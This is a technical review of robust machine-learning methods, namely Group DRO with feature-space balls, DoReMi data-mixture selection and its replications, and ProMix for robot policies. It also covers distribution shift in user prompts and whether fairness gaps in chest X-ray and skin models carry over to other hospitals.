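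In each training iteration, the algorithm moves an example's features in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls them back if they leave the ball. It then raises the weight of groups with high losses, as in Group DRO, and updates the network on the moved features.

For two classes and a linear final layer with weights $w$, the effect has a simple form. If $m$ is the margin, meaning the score in favour of the correct class, the worst move within the ball lowers it by $\epsilon_g \lVert w \rVert$. The loss on the example becomes

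$$\log\left(1 + e^{-m + \epsilon_g \lVert w \rVert}\right).$$

Suppose $\lVert w \rVert = 2$, and the radius is 0.5 for the blond men and 0.07 for the largest group. An example with a margin of 1 has an ordinary loss of 0.31. The worst move raises this loss to 0.35 in the largest group and to 0.69 among the blond men. The method therefore pushes the model toward wider margins on groups with few examples, and it also gives those groups more weight because their loss is higher.

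Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, published a similar method a month earlier. They also put a ball around each group but use the average distance that probability moves, instead of the largest. An exact solution is impractical for neural networks, so they charge the adversary a price γ for distance. Starting from a training example $(x, y)$, the adversary looks for the example $(x', y')$ that maximizes

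$$\ell(x', y'; \theta) - \gamma\, c\big((x,y), (x',y')\big),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the move. It keeps moving an example only while each further step raises the loss by more than it costs. A high γ keeps examples close to where they started, while a low one allows large changes. Konti and colleagues report advantages over ERM, Group DRO and a single ball around all the data on financial records.

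### What a wider set costs

Widening the set can never lower the worst-case loss, because the adversary keeps all its old options. If moving an example by one unit changes the loss by at most $K$, and $L_g$ is the ordinary loss on group $g$, then every distribution in the set has an expected loss of at most

$$\max_g\, (L_g + K\epsilon_g).$$

For a test distribution with new examples near the old ones, this bound is much tighter than the one from ordinary Group DRO, which allows for the largest possible loss on anything new. But the bound loosens as the radius grows, and a model trained for large changes may be less accurate on the data it is most likely to receive. In the experiments by Jo and colleagues, the drop in accuracy was small. Average accuracy on the changed faces was 91.3%, compared with 92.4% for Group DRO, and the two methods were about equal on the original datasets.

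The radius also has to match a shift that nobody has seen yet. The method's worst-group accuracy still fell by 18 points when the blond men in the images wore glasses, so either the ball did not contain most of the new images or the network could not fit everything inside it. A larger radius would protect against more changes, including many that never occur. Some points in the ball may not correspond to any possible image. Jo and colleagues argue that such points make little difference in practice, but they rely on an assumption about how features are distributed that they don't prove.

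Another difficulty with measuring distance in learned features is that a network could double all its features and halve the weights of its final layer. Its predictions would stay the same, but the extra margin that a fixed radius requires would be halved. A penalty on large weights may prevent this. Distances between pixels can't be rescaled this way, but they capture the wrong changes. The adversarial training that Santurkar and colleagues tested applies the same idea with one group and pixel distances, and it did little for new subclasses.

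The amount of computation depends on where the adversary operates. Jo and colleagues need only one extra step through the final layer for each example, whereas Konti and colleagues search for a damaging version of every training example before each update of the network. Both methods search only approximately, so even when the training loss is low, the set may still contain a worse distribution than the search found.

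A ball around a known group covers a missing group only if the two are close. Seabirds may be close enough to waterfowl, and polar bears might be close enough to brown bears if brown bears were in the training data. But a radius large enough to cover every animal the network might be given would also cover animals with other labels, so the method would require the network to label a wolf's features "bear".

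## Choosing a language model's training mixture by its worst domain

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) use worst-case training only to choose the proportions of a training set, whereas the methods so far use it to produce the model that will face the shift. They then discard the worst-case model and train a much larger language model in the ordinary way on data mixed in those proportions. The large model did much better than one trained on the original proportions, even on question-answering tasks that were not among the training domains. On its face, this is a second success for worst-case training outside its guarantee, and a far bigger one than the hotel reviews.

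### Three training runs

The first step is to train a small reference model by ERM on some default mixture of the domains. Its loss on a text indicates how predictable that text is for a model of its size. Bigram models were used for the same purpose in topic CVaR.

Next, a proxy model with the same architecture and size trains with Group DRO. If $L_i(\theta)$ is the mean loss per token on domain $i$, the objective is the worst excess loss over the $k$ domains:

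$$\min_\theta\; \max_{q}\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i \left[ L_i(\theta) - L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}}) \right],$$

where the weights $q_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The weights follow the Group DRO update, with excess losses in place of raw ones. The algorithm also averages the weights over the whole run.

Finally, the large model trains by ERM on data sampled according to those average weights.

Suppose there are three domains with equal weights, and the proxy's excess losses are 0.3 on web text, 0.1 on Wikipedia and 0 on arXiv papers. Xie and colleagues use a step size of 1, so one update multiplies the weights by $e^{0.3}$, $e^{0.1}$ and 1. After rescaling they are 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. If the excess losses stayed the same for ten steps, the weights would reach about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the averages over the ten steps would be 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. (The algorithm also mixes in 0.1% of the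 uniform weights at each step, so no domain disappears completely.)

The excess loss in the weight update differs slightly from the one in the objective because the algorithm computes it token by token and replaces negative values with zero. If the proxy's loss is 0.2 higher than the reference's on half of a domain's tokens and 0.2 lower on the other half, the true excess loss is zero, but the update uses 0.1. A domain can therefore gain weight because the two models' losses differ on individual tokens, even if their average losses are equal.

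The proxy could in principle match the reference model, which would make every excess loss zero, so the best possible proxy has a worst excess loss of zero or less. If its worst excess loss is below zero, the proxy has a lower loss than the reference on every domain.

### Results on The Pile and GLaM

The main experiment used The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text in 22 domains, whose creators had set the default weights by judgement. The reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters each and the large model had 8 billion, so the search for weights added only 8% to the compute needed to train the large model.

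Xie and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter models on four question-answering tasks and on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Each prompt contained one worked example. Average accuracy was 20.0% with the default weights and 26.6% with the new ones. The model with the new weights matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, which the paper reports as a 2.6-fold speed-up. Its perplexity was also lower on all 22 domains, including those whose share had fallen to almost nothing.

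The 6.5-point gain is the largest of four results. The other three gains were 1.1, 2.5 and 2.3 points, with proxies of 70 million, 150 million and 1 billion parameters respectively. Two of those three final models did worse than the baseline on SQuADv2, one of the question-answering tasks. The average gain was about 2 points when the proxy and the final model were the same size.

The perplexity result also calls for some caution, because the baseline's log-perplexities are unusually similar across domains. They range only from 1.58 on film subtitles to 1.71 on chat logs, with source code and books both at 1.65. Text types this different normally vary much more in predictability. If the measurement partly blended the domains, the 22 improvements would be closer to a single improvement than to 22 separate ones.

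On the GLaM dataset, which has eight domains, Xie and colleagues compared DoReMi with a stronger baseline, a mixture whose weights Google researchers had already tuned on downstream tasks, including tasks in this evaluation. DoReMi started from uniform weights, and its first round produced a model about as good as one trained on the uniform mixture. A second round used the first round's weights to train a new reference model. The resulting large model matched the one trained with the tuned weights, and DoReMi's weights were similar to the tuned ones.

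| GLaM domain | DoReMi, round 2 | Tuned on tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Conversations | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Books | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Wikipedia | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Forums | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| News | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Matching the tuned weights without seeing any task is impressive, and is better evidence than the Pile result that the method finds generally useful mixtures. But no re-weighting had much effect on GLaM, so the tuned weights were easier to match. The first round used the same worst-case objective as the second but brought no gain over uniform weights, so the choice of reference model evidently matters a lot.

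### How every domain could improve

Perplexity on arXiv papers falls even though their share of the training data drops from 10.5% to 0.4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains need few examples, and that very unpredictable ones also need few because they resemble what a model guesses before any training. The samples this frees can go to domains in between, where they help most, and some of what the model learns there transfers to the other domains.

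They illustrate part of this with a small calculation. A learner estimates word frequencies separately in each domain, starting from the guess that all words are equally common. With $n$ samples, and a starting guess that counts as one sample, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{nH + \Delta}{(n+1)^2},$$

where $H$ measures how unpredictable the domain is and Δ how wrong the starting guess is. Take three domains with three words each. The first always uses the same word ($H = 0$, Δ = 0.67), the second uses the words with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 ($H = 0.46$, Δ = 0.21), and the third uses all three equally ($H = 0.67$, Δ = 0). With ten samples each, the errors are 0.0055, 0.040 and 0.055. Moving the third domain's samples to the others, so that they have 11, 19 and none, lowers the errors to 0.0046, 0.022 and 0.

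So a better mixture can improve performance on every domain. But the example works because the starting guess is exactly right for the third domain, and a language model's starting guess is not even close to right for arXiv papers or source code. The example also has no transfer between domains, since each has its own parameters. In a real language model, most of the improvement on such domains probably has to come from transfer from web text.

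### Worst-case protection or more web text?

Group DRO's guarantee doesn't cover any of the task results, because it bounds the proxy model's loss on mixtures of the 22 domains, while the large model is trained by ERM and tested on trivia questions. The gain must come from the mixture, which changed mainly in one direction. The table gives the shares of selected domains in percent.

| Domain | Default | 280M proxy | 1B proxy |
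|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (Common Crawl web text) | 11.2 | 60.6 | 12.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (other web text) | 12.5 | 10.2 | 32.9 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| PubMed abstracts | 8.5 | 1.1 | 14.6 |
| PubMed Central articles | 10.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| arXiv | 10.5 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| StackExchange | 9.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

The two proxies favour different web corpora, and their weights for PubMed abstracts differ by a factor of 13. Xie and colleagues take these differences as a sign that the search has several local optima. Yet both proxies raised the combined share of the two web corpora from 24%, to 71% with the smaller proxy and 45% with the larger. The smaller proxy's mixture gained 6.5 points and the larger's gained 2.3. Two mixtures can't establish a trend, but these results are what one would expect if diverse web text caused the gain.

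The proxies, which are the models that worst-case training produced, provide more direct evidence. Xie and colleagues compared them with ordinary models of the same size. The 280-million-parameter proxy beat its baseline on 19 of 22 domains, but the proxies with 510 million, 760 million and 1 billion parameters did worse than their baselines on all 22. At 1 billion parameters, the proxy's highest log-perplexity on any domain was 2.11, compared with 1.94 for the baseline. That baseline is also the reference model, and the proxy could have matched it, so the optimiser reached a clearly worse solution than one known to exist.

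Even so, an ordinary model improved when its training data was sampled according to the 1-billion-parameter proxy's weights. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying losses by the weights, as the proxy does, works less well than sampling data in the same proportions. That may be right, but it means the robust training method did not protect the proxy itself, and the benefit came from training another model by ERM on a different data mixture.

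The excess loss mattered. When the adversary used the proxy's raw loss instead, the resulting 280-million-parameter model was worse than the baseline on every domain, and its highest log-perplexity was 2.66, against the baseline's 2.39. On The Pile, Xie and colleagues compared their weights only with the default weights, not with simple alternatives such as uniform weights or a mixture filled with web text.

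A worst-case objective is probably not essential to finding a mixture with about 60% Common Crawl, because a later method without one reached a similar mixture. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) gives Pile-CC a weight of 0.59, close to DoReMi's 0.61, and Wikipedia 0.31. The method's search used less than 1/87 of DoReMi's computation, and the paper reports that DoReMi's weights oscillated heavily during training.

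### Later comparisons with simpler mixtures

Researchers who re-ran DoReMi found smaller benefits than the original paper reported. Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, compared nine ways of mixing the data in Dolma, a collection of 2.1 trillion tokens. Three were versions of DoReMi with different reference mixtures. The models had 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters and were scored by their loss on correct answers to tests of coding, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge.

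The best of the nine was UniMax, a rule that uses only the size of each dataset. It makes the weights as equal as possible while limiting how often the model may repeat any dataset:

$$\min_w \sum_i w_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{B\, w_i}{t_i} \le C,$$

where $B$ is the number of training tokens, $t_i$ the number in dataset $i$, and $C$ the maximum number of passes. With datasets of 5, 50 and 500 billion tokens, a budget of 100 billion and one pass, the smallest dataset supplies all its 5 billion tokens and the other two supply 47.5 billion each.

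UniMax had the best average rank both when data was plentiful and when Held and colleagues simulated a shortage that forced them to repeat data. They conclude that the diversity and amount of data matter most. Their own method extends UniMax, so they had some interest in its success, but they tested the three DoReMi versions with the same code base, data and evaluation as the other methods.

*DataFlex* (2026), a software framework for comparing such methods, includes a test against natural proportions. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 6 or 30 billion tokens from the seven domains of SlimPajama. DoReMi used a proxy model with half a billion parameters. The table shows log-perplexity, where lower is better.

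| Domain | 6B, natural | 6B, DoReMi | 30B, natural | 30B, DoReMi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.28 | 4.11 | 3.72 | 3.73 |
| C4 (web text) | 4.53 | 4.36 | 3.51 | 3.50 |
| GitHub | 2.64 | 3.42 | 3.16 | 2.97 |
| Books | 4.78 | 4.66 | 5.33 | 5.21 |
| arXiv | 3.51 | 3.41 | 4.54 | 4.44 |
| Wikipedia | 3.55 | 4.00 | 3.22 | 2.99 |
| StackExchange | 3.40 | 3.79 | 2.85 | 2.71 |
| All | 4.22 | 4.13 | 3.58 | 3.56 |

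At 6 billion tokens, DoReMi improved performance on the two largest domains, both web text, but worsened it on GitHub, Wikipedia and StackExchange. Perplexity on GitHub more than doubled, so the worst excess loss relative to the natural mixture was 0.78, whereas the objective is meant to push it to zero or below. At 30 billion tokens, DoReMi improved performance on six of the seven domains, though the overall gain was only 0.02. The results at the two budgets shouldn't be compared, because the natural mixture did worse on GitHub, books and arXiv with five times as much data, which suggests that something else changed.

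DoReMi also raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 25.3% to 25.8% with 6 billion tokens and from 25.5% to 26.0% with 30 billion. Guessing among the four answers gives 25%. The test has about 14,000 questions, so chance moves a score at this level by around 0.4 points, and these gains are weak evidence of improvement.

SlimPajama is already 83% web text in its natural proportions. If DoReMi helped on The Pile mainly by adding web text, it should help less on SlimPajama, and the overall gains there were small. The models were also much smaller than 8 billion parameters, so the comparison is inconclusive.

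The most favourable later results for DoReMi come from *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026). Validation perplexity on SlimPajama was 3.09 with the paper's own method, 3.30 with DoReMi, 4.13 with uniform weights and 4.51 with RegMix, which trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a regression to predict the best one. Uniform weights over SlimPajama's seven domains would cut web text from 83% to 29%, so if the validation data has the natural proportions, almost any web-heavy mixture should beat uniform weights. The paper gives no result for training on the natural proportions.

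### A version for robots

Robotics domains often differ in the robot as well as the task, so a test on a new domain could be a severe general shift. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) adapts DoReMi to models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It uses about 9,500 recorded demonstrations in seven domains, such as opening doors with one robot and inserting pegs with another.

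They add an entropy term, scaled by λ, to the adversary's objective to favor spreading weight across domains. For fixed excess losses $g_i$, the adversary's best weights are then proportional to $\exp(g_i/\lambda)$. At their setting of λ = 0.1, a domain gets 2.7 times the weight of another if its excess loss is 0.1 higher, and 20 times if it is 0.3 higher. A large λ makes the weights nearly uniform, while a λ near zero puts almost all the weight on the domain with the highest excess loss.

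A proxy with 15 million trainable parameters determined the mixture weights, which were then used to train a 50-million-parameter model. The table gives success rates in percent on real robots. Re-Mix is an earlier adaptation of DoReMi that uses full-size models to search for the weights.

| Mixture | Average | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 64.1 | 47.2 |
| Uniform | 68.4 | 51.4 |
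| Set by experts | 70.3 | 54.6 |
| Re-Mix | 74.8 | 65.4 |
| ProMix | 76.2 | 68.5 |
| ProMix with raw losses | 72.4 | 54.2 |
| ProMix without the entropy term | 73.8 | 48.7 |

ProMix and Re-Mix do not differ significantly in average success, but ProMix needs less compute. Its search takes 11 GPU-hours whatever the size of the final model, while a full-size search with 7 billion parameters takes 192. The last row of the table uses the purest form of the worst-case objective, yet its worst domain did slightly worse than under uniform weights. Its weights had collapsed onto very few domains. DoReMi avoids this collapse partly by averaging weights over the whole run, which also makes its final weights less extreme than the adversary's.

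Sima and colleagues list success rates for five of the seven domains, and all five rose. But the average over all seven implies that the mean success rate for the other two, wiping tables and handling mugs, fell from about 80.5% under uniform weights to 74.9%. These two domains have the most demonstrations.

The evaluation used 15 held-out tasks, with 20 attempts at each, but every task ran on the robot that had supplied the training data for its domain. The tasks may have been new to the model, but the robots and the broad kinds of task were not. The worst-domain gain is therefore good evidence for balance among familiar domains, but the experiment did not test the model on an unfamiliar robot. ProMix also beat uniform weights in the transfer to a 7-billion-parameter model, but that transfer did not change the test data.

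### Does web-scale training remove the problem?

If a training set included every kind of data, any shift at test time would be a subpopulation shift, and the distinction between subpopulation shift and general shift would no longer matter in practice. *Contextures* (2025), a theory of how pretrained models represent data, comes close to this position, arguing that for foundation models "it suffices to study subpopulation shift". The pretraining set is so large that a test example is very unlikely to have no counterpart in it, and people rarely use a model on a completely new distribution without fine-tuning it first.

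*LMD3* (2024), a study of how a model's performance depends on similar training text, goes to the opposite extreme and counts a text as in-distribution only if it was taken directly from the training corpus. All 14,042 MMLU test questions therefore count as out-of-distribution for The Pile. This rule is convenient for an experiment, but it would make even a newly written Wikipedia article a general shift.

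The definition in *Contextures* requires only that test data be possible under the training distribution. It does not limit the density ratio, and adding data does not by itself lower that ratio. A corpus ten times larger with the same composition has ten times as many hotel reviews, but their share of the corpus is the same. Scale can therefore make a model much better on rare material without making the DRO guarantee any more useful for it. When a large model does well on such a test, it is probably because of the amount of relevant data and what the model learned from the rest of the corpus.

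An experiment on real users' prompts casts doubt on the second reason. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat, a collection of a million queries to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They divided the English prompts by month, by type of user (early or late adopter, heavy or light user) and by location. They then fine-tuned three pretrained models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts and answers from one part and tested them on prompts from another, for 192 combinations of training and test data.

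They measured the shift mainly with MAUVE, which converts texts to numerical vectors, groups the vectors into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two sets. A score near 1 means the sets are alike. They measured performance by comparing each model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data from the same part as the test. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The table gives averages over the three models.

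| Shift | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Other user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Other locations | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random pairs of samples had a MAUVE of 0.96, so all three shifts are real. The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons lost to the oracle, not a fall in accuracy. A model can lose a comparison even when its answer is good.

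For user groups and locations, Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair in both directions. Models trained on a different group or location lost to the oracle almost everywhere, so the match between training and test data mattered. If the data from California were simply better than the data from Tokyo, the model trained on California would have won in both places. For months, the oracle's training data overlapped heavily with the other model's, which may be why the two performed almost equally well.

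The size of the measured shift doesn't explain the results, though. User groups differed less than months did by MAUVE, yet their loss rate was twice as high. Locations had about the same loss rate as user groups, even though their prompts had far less in common. Repeated prompts may be part of the reason. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often submit the same template with small changes, so an oracle trained on the same users' prompts could have seen close variants of the test prompts, even though no exact prompt appeared in both sets. Splitting the data so that no user supplied both the oracle's training prompts and the test prompts would show how much this contributed.

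Measured by perplexity, however, the prompts from other months, groups and places looked much closer to random samples, and Seegmiller and Preum suggest that pretraining had already covered such text. The models could predict the new prompts fairly well and still give answers that the judge rated worse than the oracle's. So *Contextures* may be right that pretraining covers most of what users write, but that coverage did not make behaviour learned from a much narrower set of examples robust to these shifts.

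Pretraining on broader data does not extend the guarantee from robust fine-tuning. If a developer fine-tunes a model with Group DRO on prompts from California and Massachusetts, the robustness set contains only mixtures of those two groups. Prompts from Paris remain outside it, no matter how many French web pages were in the pretraining data.

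## Medical models made fair at one hospital and used at another

Different hospitals usually treat the same groups of patients, such as men and women, young and old. A developer can therefore train a diagnostic model to work equally well for every group at one hospital and hope that it will do so at another. The Camelyon17 results don't show whether this works, because they compare average accuracy at a new hospital, not accuracy by patient group.

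Researchers usually measure fairness by the fairness gap, the difference between two groups' error rates. A change in the groups' proportions alone would not change this gap. So if the gap changes by more than chance would explain, the distribution of data within at least one group must have changed.

### Equal error rates that come apart

Suppose a model misses 5% of severe cases of a disease and 30% of mild ones, whatever the patient's age. At hospital A, 60% of cases are severe among both older and younger patients, so the model misses the same share in each group:

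$$0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 30\% = 15\%.$$

At hospital B, older patients have the same mix of cases as at the first hospital, but only 20% of younger patients' cases are severe, perhaps because a screening programme finds their disease early. The model now misses 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25% of cases among younger patients and still 15% among older ones. The gap has grown from 0 to 10 points, although the model's miss rate for each kind of case is unchanged.

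All four combinations of age and severity occur at hospital A, so Group DRO's guarantee over those four groups would cover hospital B. If Group DRO used only the two age groups, their losses would be equal and it would have nothing to correct.

### Six collections of chest X-rays

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of such a move. Four of its five authors also wrote *Change is Hard*. The study used six public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, two from Bethesda (NIH and SIIM), PadChest from Alicante and VinDr from Hanoi. In the main experiments, the team trained models on the 357,167 Boston images and tested them on the other five collections combined. The models had to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, or recognise that an image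 showed no finding.

The study compared six training methods. Three were ERM, ERM with groups resampled to equal size, and Group DRO. Two others, DANN and CDANN, are designed to remove demographic information from the network's features. In DANN, a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from those features, and the main network is trained to make it fail. CDANN does this separately for each diagnosis. The sixth method averages the network's weights over the course of training. The study trained 3,456 models in total, using each method on four tasks with four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, or sex and race together), 12 settings, and three runs per setting.

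Yang and colleagues focused on errors that could leave an illness untreated. For the three diseases, they compared false negative rates, the share of sick patients the model misses. For "no finding", they compared false positive rates, because a false positive there is a sick patient the model calls healthy. The age gap, for example, was the difference in error rate between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

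In Boston, models trained with ERM had gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. For detecting an enlarged heart, the age gap was about 20 points, and both Group DRO and DANN could close it on data from the training distribution with little loss of AUROC.

Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC on the outside data, for every combination of task and patient grouping. Fairness gaps were less predictable. For each of the 16 combinations, Yang and colleagues correlated the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps on the outside data. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age. For a collapsed lung with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones on the outside data. Five combinations had negative correlations, and three had positive correlations below 0.5.

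The other eight must have had correlations of at least 0.5, so the gap at the home hospital was a useful guide in about half the cases. A high correlation means that the models that were fairer at home also tended to be fairer elsewhere, but it doesn't show how large the gaps were elsewhere, and all the models may have become less fair.

One model that moved in the opposite direction, from Stanford to Boston, shows how a gap can appear. It was an ERM model for "no finding", and its false positive rates for women and men at Stanford were within 0.1 points of each other. In Boston, the women's rate was 3.2 points higher. If $e_g(A)$ and $e_g(B)$ are the error rates for group $g$ at the old and new sites, the new gap is

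$$e_1(B) - e_2(B) = \big[e_1(A) - e_2(A)\big] + \big[e_1(B) - e_1(A)\big] - \big[e_2(B) - e_2(A)\big].$$

The women's rate rose by 3.9 points and the men's by 0.8, which accounts for nearly the whole gap. This breakdown is true by definition, so it shows where the gap comes from but not why it arose. The decision threshold may be part of the reason. Yang and colleagues chose it separately for each dataset, using a rule that depends on how common the label is. "No finding" applies to 40% of the Boston images but only 10% of the Stanford ones. If they also reset the threshold for outside data, the model would have called more patients healthy in Boston even if the images had looked the same.

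### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

Yang and colleagues next asked which model a developer who has data only from the first hospital should choose. They kept models whose AUROC was close to that of the best ERM model and tried eight rules for choosing among them. For each rule, they compared the chosen model's gap on outside data with that of the "oracle", the model with the smallest gap there. They averaged the results over 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient grouping.

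Two rules that chose the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group worked better than choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap at the training hospital. When the researchers took the model with the smallest gap at that hospital from each training method, DANN came closest to the oracle on average, ahead of Group DRO and the four other methods.

Demographic shortcuts, a form of spurious correlation, could explain this result. Old age and an enlarged heart can occur together more often at one hospital than at another. Group DRO can equalise the losses in Boston while the network still uses age, whereas DANN is designed to remove the age information.

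The published p-values for these comparisons, which are as small as $10^{-117}$, overstate the statistical support. A rank-sum test of 42 results against 42 others cannot give a p-value below about $10^{-24}$, so the test apparently treated 1,000 random resamples of the same results as independent observations. DANN may well be better on average, but the p-values don't measure how reliably it would do better at another hospital.

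*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves that removing demographic information has fundamental limitations when the test data follows the training distribution. Discarding information cannot improve the best possible prediction on the same data, so any advantage in accuracy has to come from a shift. Jones and colleagues argue that this advantage depends on what caused the bias in the data. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) warns in its subtitle that removal can create new bias, though its experiment on the Stanford X-rays used the same altered distribution for training and testing.

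It is also hard to tell whether demographic information is gone from a model's features. Yang and colleagues measured it with logistic regression, which detects only linear patterns. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), the researchers removed all linear demographic information from the features of chest X-ray models, but nonlinear classifiers could still recover some demographic information.

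### A correction that made the gap larger

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) use causal diagrams in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* to work out when a model that is fair at one hospital should stay fair at another. The simplest diagram has a point each for the patient's demographics, the disease and the image. An arrow from disease to image means the disease directly affects what the image shows. Arrows also run from demographics to the disease and the image, since age can change both the risk of a disease and how skin looks.

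Schrouff and colleagues then add a point for the site. An arrow from site to demographics means the new site has, for example, older patients. An arrow from site to disease means patients of the same age and sex have different diseases there, or doctors label them differently. An arrow from site to image means images differ between sites even for patients with the same disease, age and sex, perhaps because of the camera. They call a shift compound when more than one arrow leaves the site.

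Equal error rates are safe when the last arrow is missing. If $X$ is the image, $Y$ the disease and $A$ the demographic group, the condition is

$$P(X \mid Y, A, \text{old site}) = P(X \mid Y, A, \text{new site}).$$

A fixed model then has the same error rate at both sites for each combination of disease and group. The move between sites is a pure subpopulation shift, with those combinations as the subpopulations. Hospital B in the earlier example violates the condition because younger patients with the disease are more likely to have mild cases there.

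Schrouff and colleagues look for arrows in the diagram by re-weighting the patients so that the two sites match on everything earlier in it, then testing whether a difference remains. The test needs some data from the new site, and it can miss a real difference if there are too few patients. They therefore use it to find problems, not to prove that a model is safe to move.

One of their two cases comes from intensive care at a single Boston medical centre. The model uses a patient's first 24 hours of records to predict whether the stay will exceed three days. They trained it on the general units and moved it to two cardiac units. Before any correction, the largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units.

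The researchers then adjusted the model's predictions by age so that each age group had the same error rates in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8, but increased it to 11.4 in the cardiac units.

The tests showed that this happened because the cardiac units had older patients and more men than the general units, and because patients of the same age and sex had different earlier illnesses and received different treatments in the two kinds of unit. Most of these differences came from the reason for admission, which the model was not given. The adjustment had compensated for what being 50 years old implied about a patient in a general unit, which was different from what it implied in a cardiac unit.

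We can adapt the example of hospitals A and B to show this. Suppose that at hospital A, 60% of older patients' cases are severe but only 20% of younger patients' cases are, so the model misses 15% of cases among older patients and 25% among younger ones. The hospital closes this gap by lowering the threshold for younger patients until the model misses 3% of their severe cases and 18% of their mild ones, or 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 18% = 15% of their cases overall. At hospital B, 60% of cases are severe in both age groups. The original model would miss 15% of cases in each group there, but the corrected model misses 15% among older patients and 9% among younger ones, so the correction has created a gap of 6 percentage points.

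### Worst-group accuracy and the gap

In that example, the correction does not make anyone at hospital B more likely to have an illness missed. The worst group's miss rate is 15% with or without the correction, but the gap between groups is larger with it. Younger patients probably get more false alarms, which neither measure includes. A model can therefore look worse when judged by the gap but no worse when judged by the worst group's miss rate.

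The second case in Schrouff and colleagues shows the two measures diverging on real data. They trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs taken in two US states, then tested it on patients from Colombia and on patients from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the right condition was among the model's top three guesses.

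| Age | United States (home) | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
| 30–44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| 45–64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| 65–89 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| Largest gap | 1.1 | 12.9 | 21.3 |

The model performed almost equally well across US age groups without any special training. Re-weighting those groups could not produce the Colombian results, because the model did worse on every age group in Colombia than on its worst age group in the US. The tests again found a compound shift. The Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency after matching on age and sex, and the photographs also differed.

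The accuracy gap between age groups was 21.3 points in Australia and 12.9 in Colombia, but the worst group's accuracy was only 2.8 points lower in Australia. About two thirds of the extra gap comes from the model's higher accuracy for the youngest patients there. The gap also depends on how patients are grouped. The largest difference between groups of skin types was 6 points in the US and 5.5 in Colombia, although the sample for the darkest skin was small.

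Group DRO's guarantee limits the gap only indirectly, because if no group's error rate exceeds 15%, no two groups can differ by more than 15 points. A small gap doesn't limit error rates, since a model that is wrong on half the cases in every group has a gap of zero. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which fine-tunes image-and-text models, reports that several models had small gaps on the Boston X-rays largely because they did poorly on everyone. Yang and colleagues warn that forcing error rates to be equal often lowers overall performance. It can also make predicted probabilities less comparable between groups. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps between age groups tended to differ more between those groups in how well their probabilities matched actual frequencies.

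For patients, the worst group's accuracy at the new hospital usually matters more than the accuracy gap between groups. But the gap can reveal that the makeup of a group has changed, so a hospital should look at both.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly agree that fairness gaps depend on the site, but none of those discussed here repeats the full design of the 2024 study. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compares race groups at two hospitals. None of its 117 chest X-ray models ranked patients significantly more accurately for one race than for another at either hospital. At a shared decision threshold, however, false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median differences of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays. The researchers suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each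 group before retraining a model. This takes little work, but the thresholds would have to come from local data. The intensive-care correction, which was also an adjustment by group, failed when it was used at another hospital.

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) supports the idea that models perform worse at new hospitals partly because the mix of patients is different. Performance was lower at four outside hospitals than at the development hospitals. When the researchers looked only at outside patients who resembled the development data, the drop shrank or vanished at three of the four. They measured overall performance, so the result is relevant to fairness only if the patients who don't resemble the development data are concentrated in particular groups.

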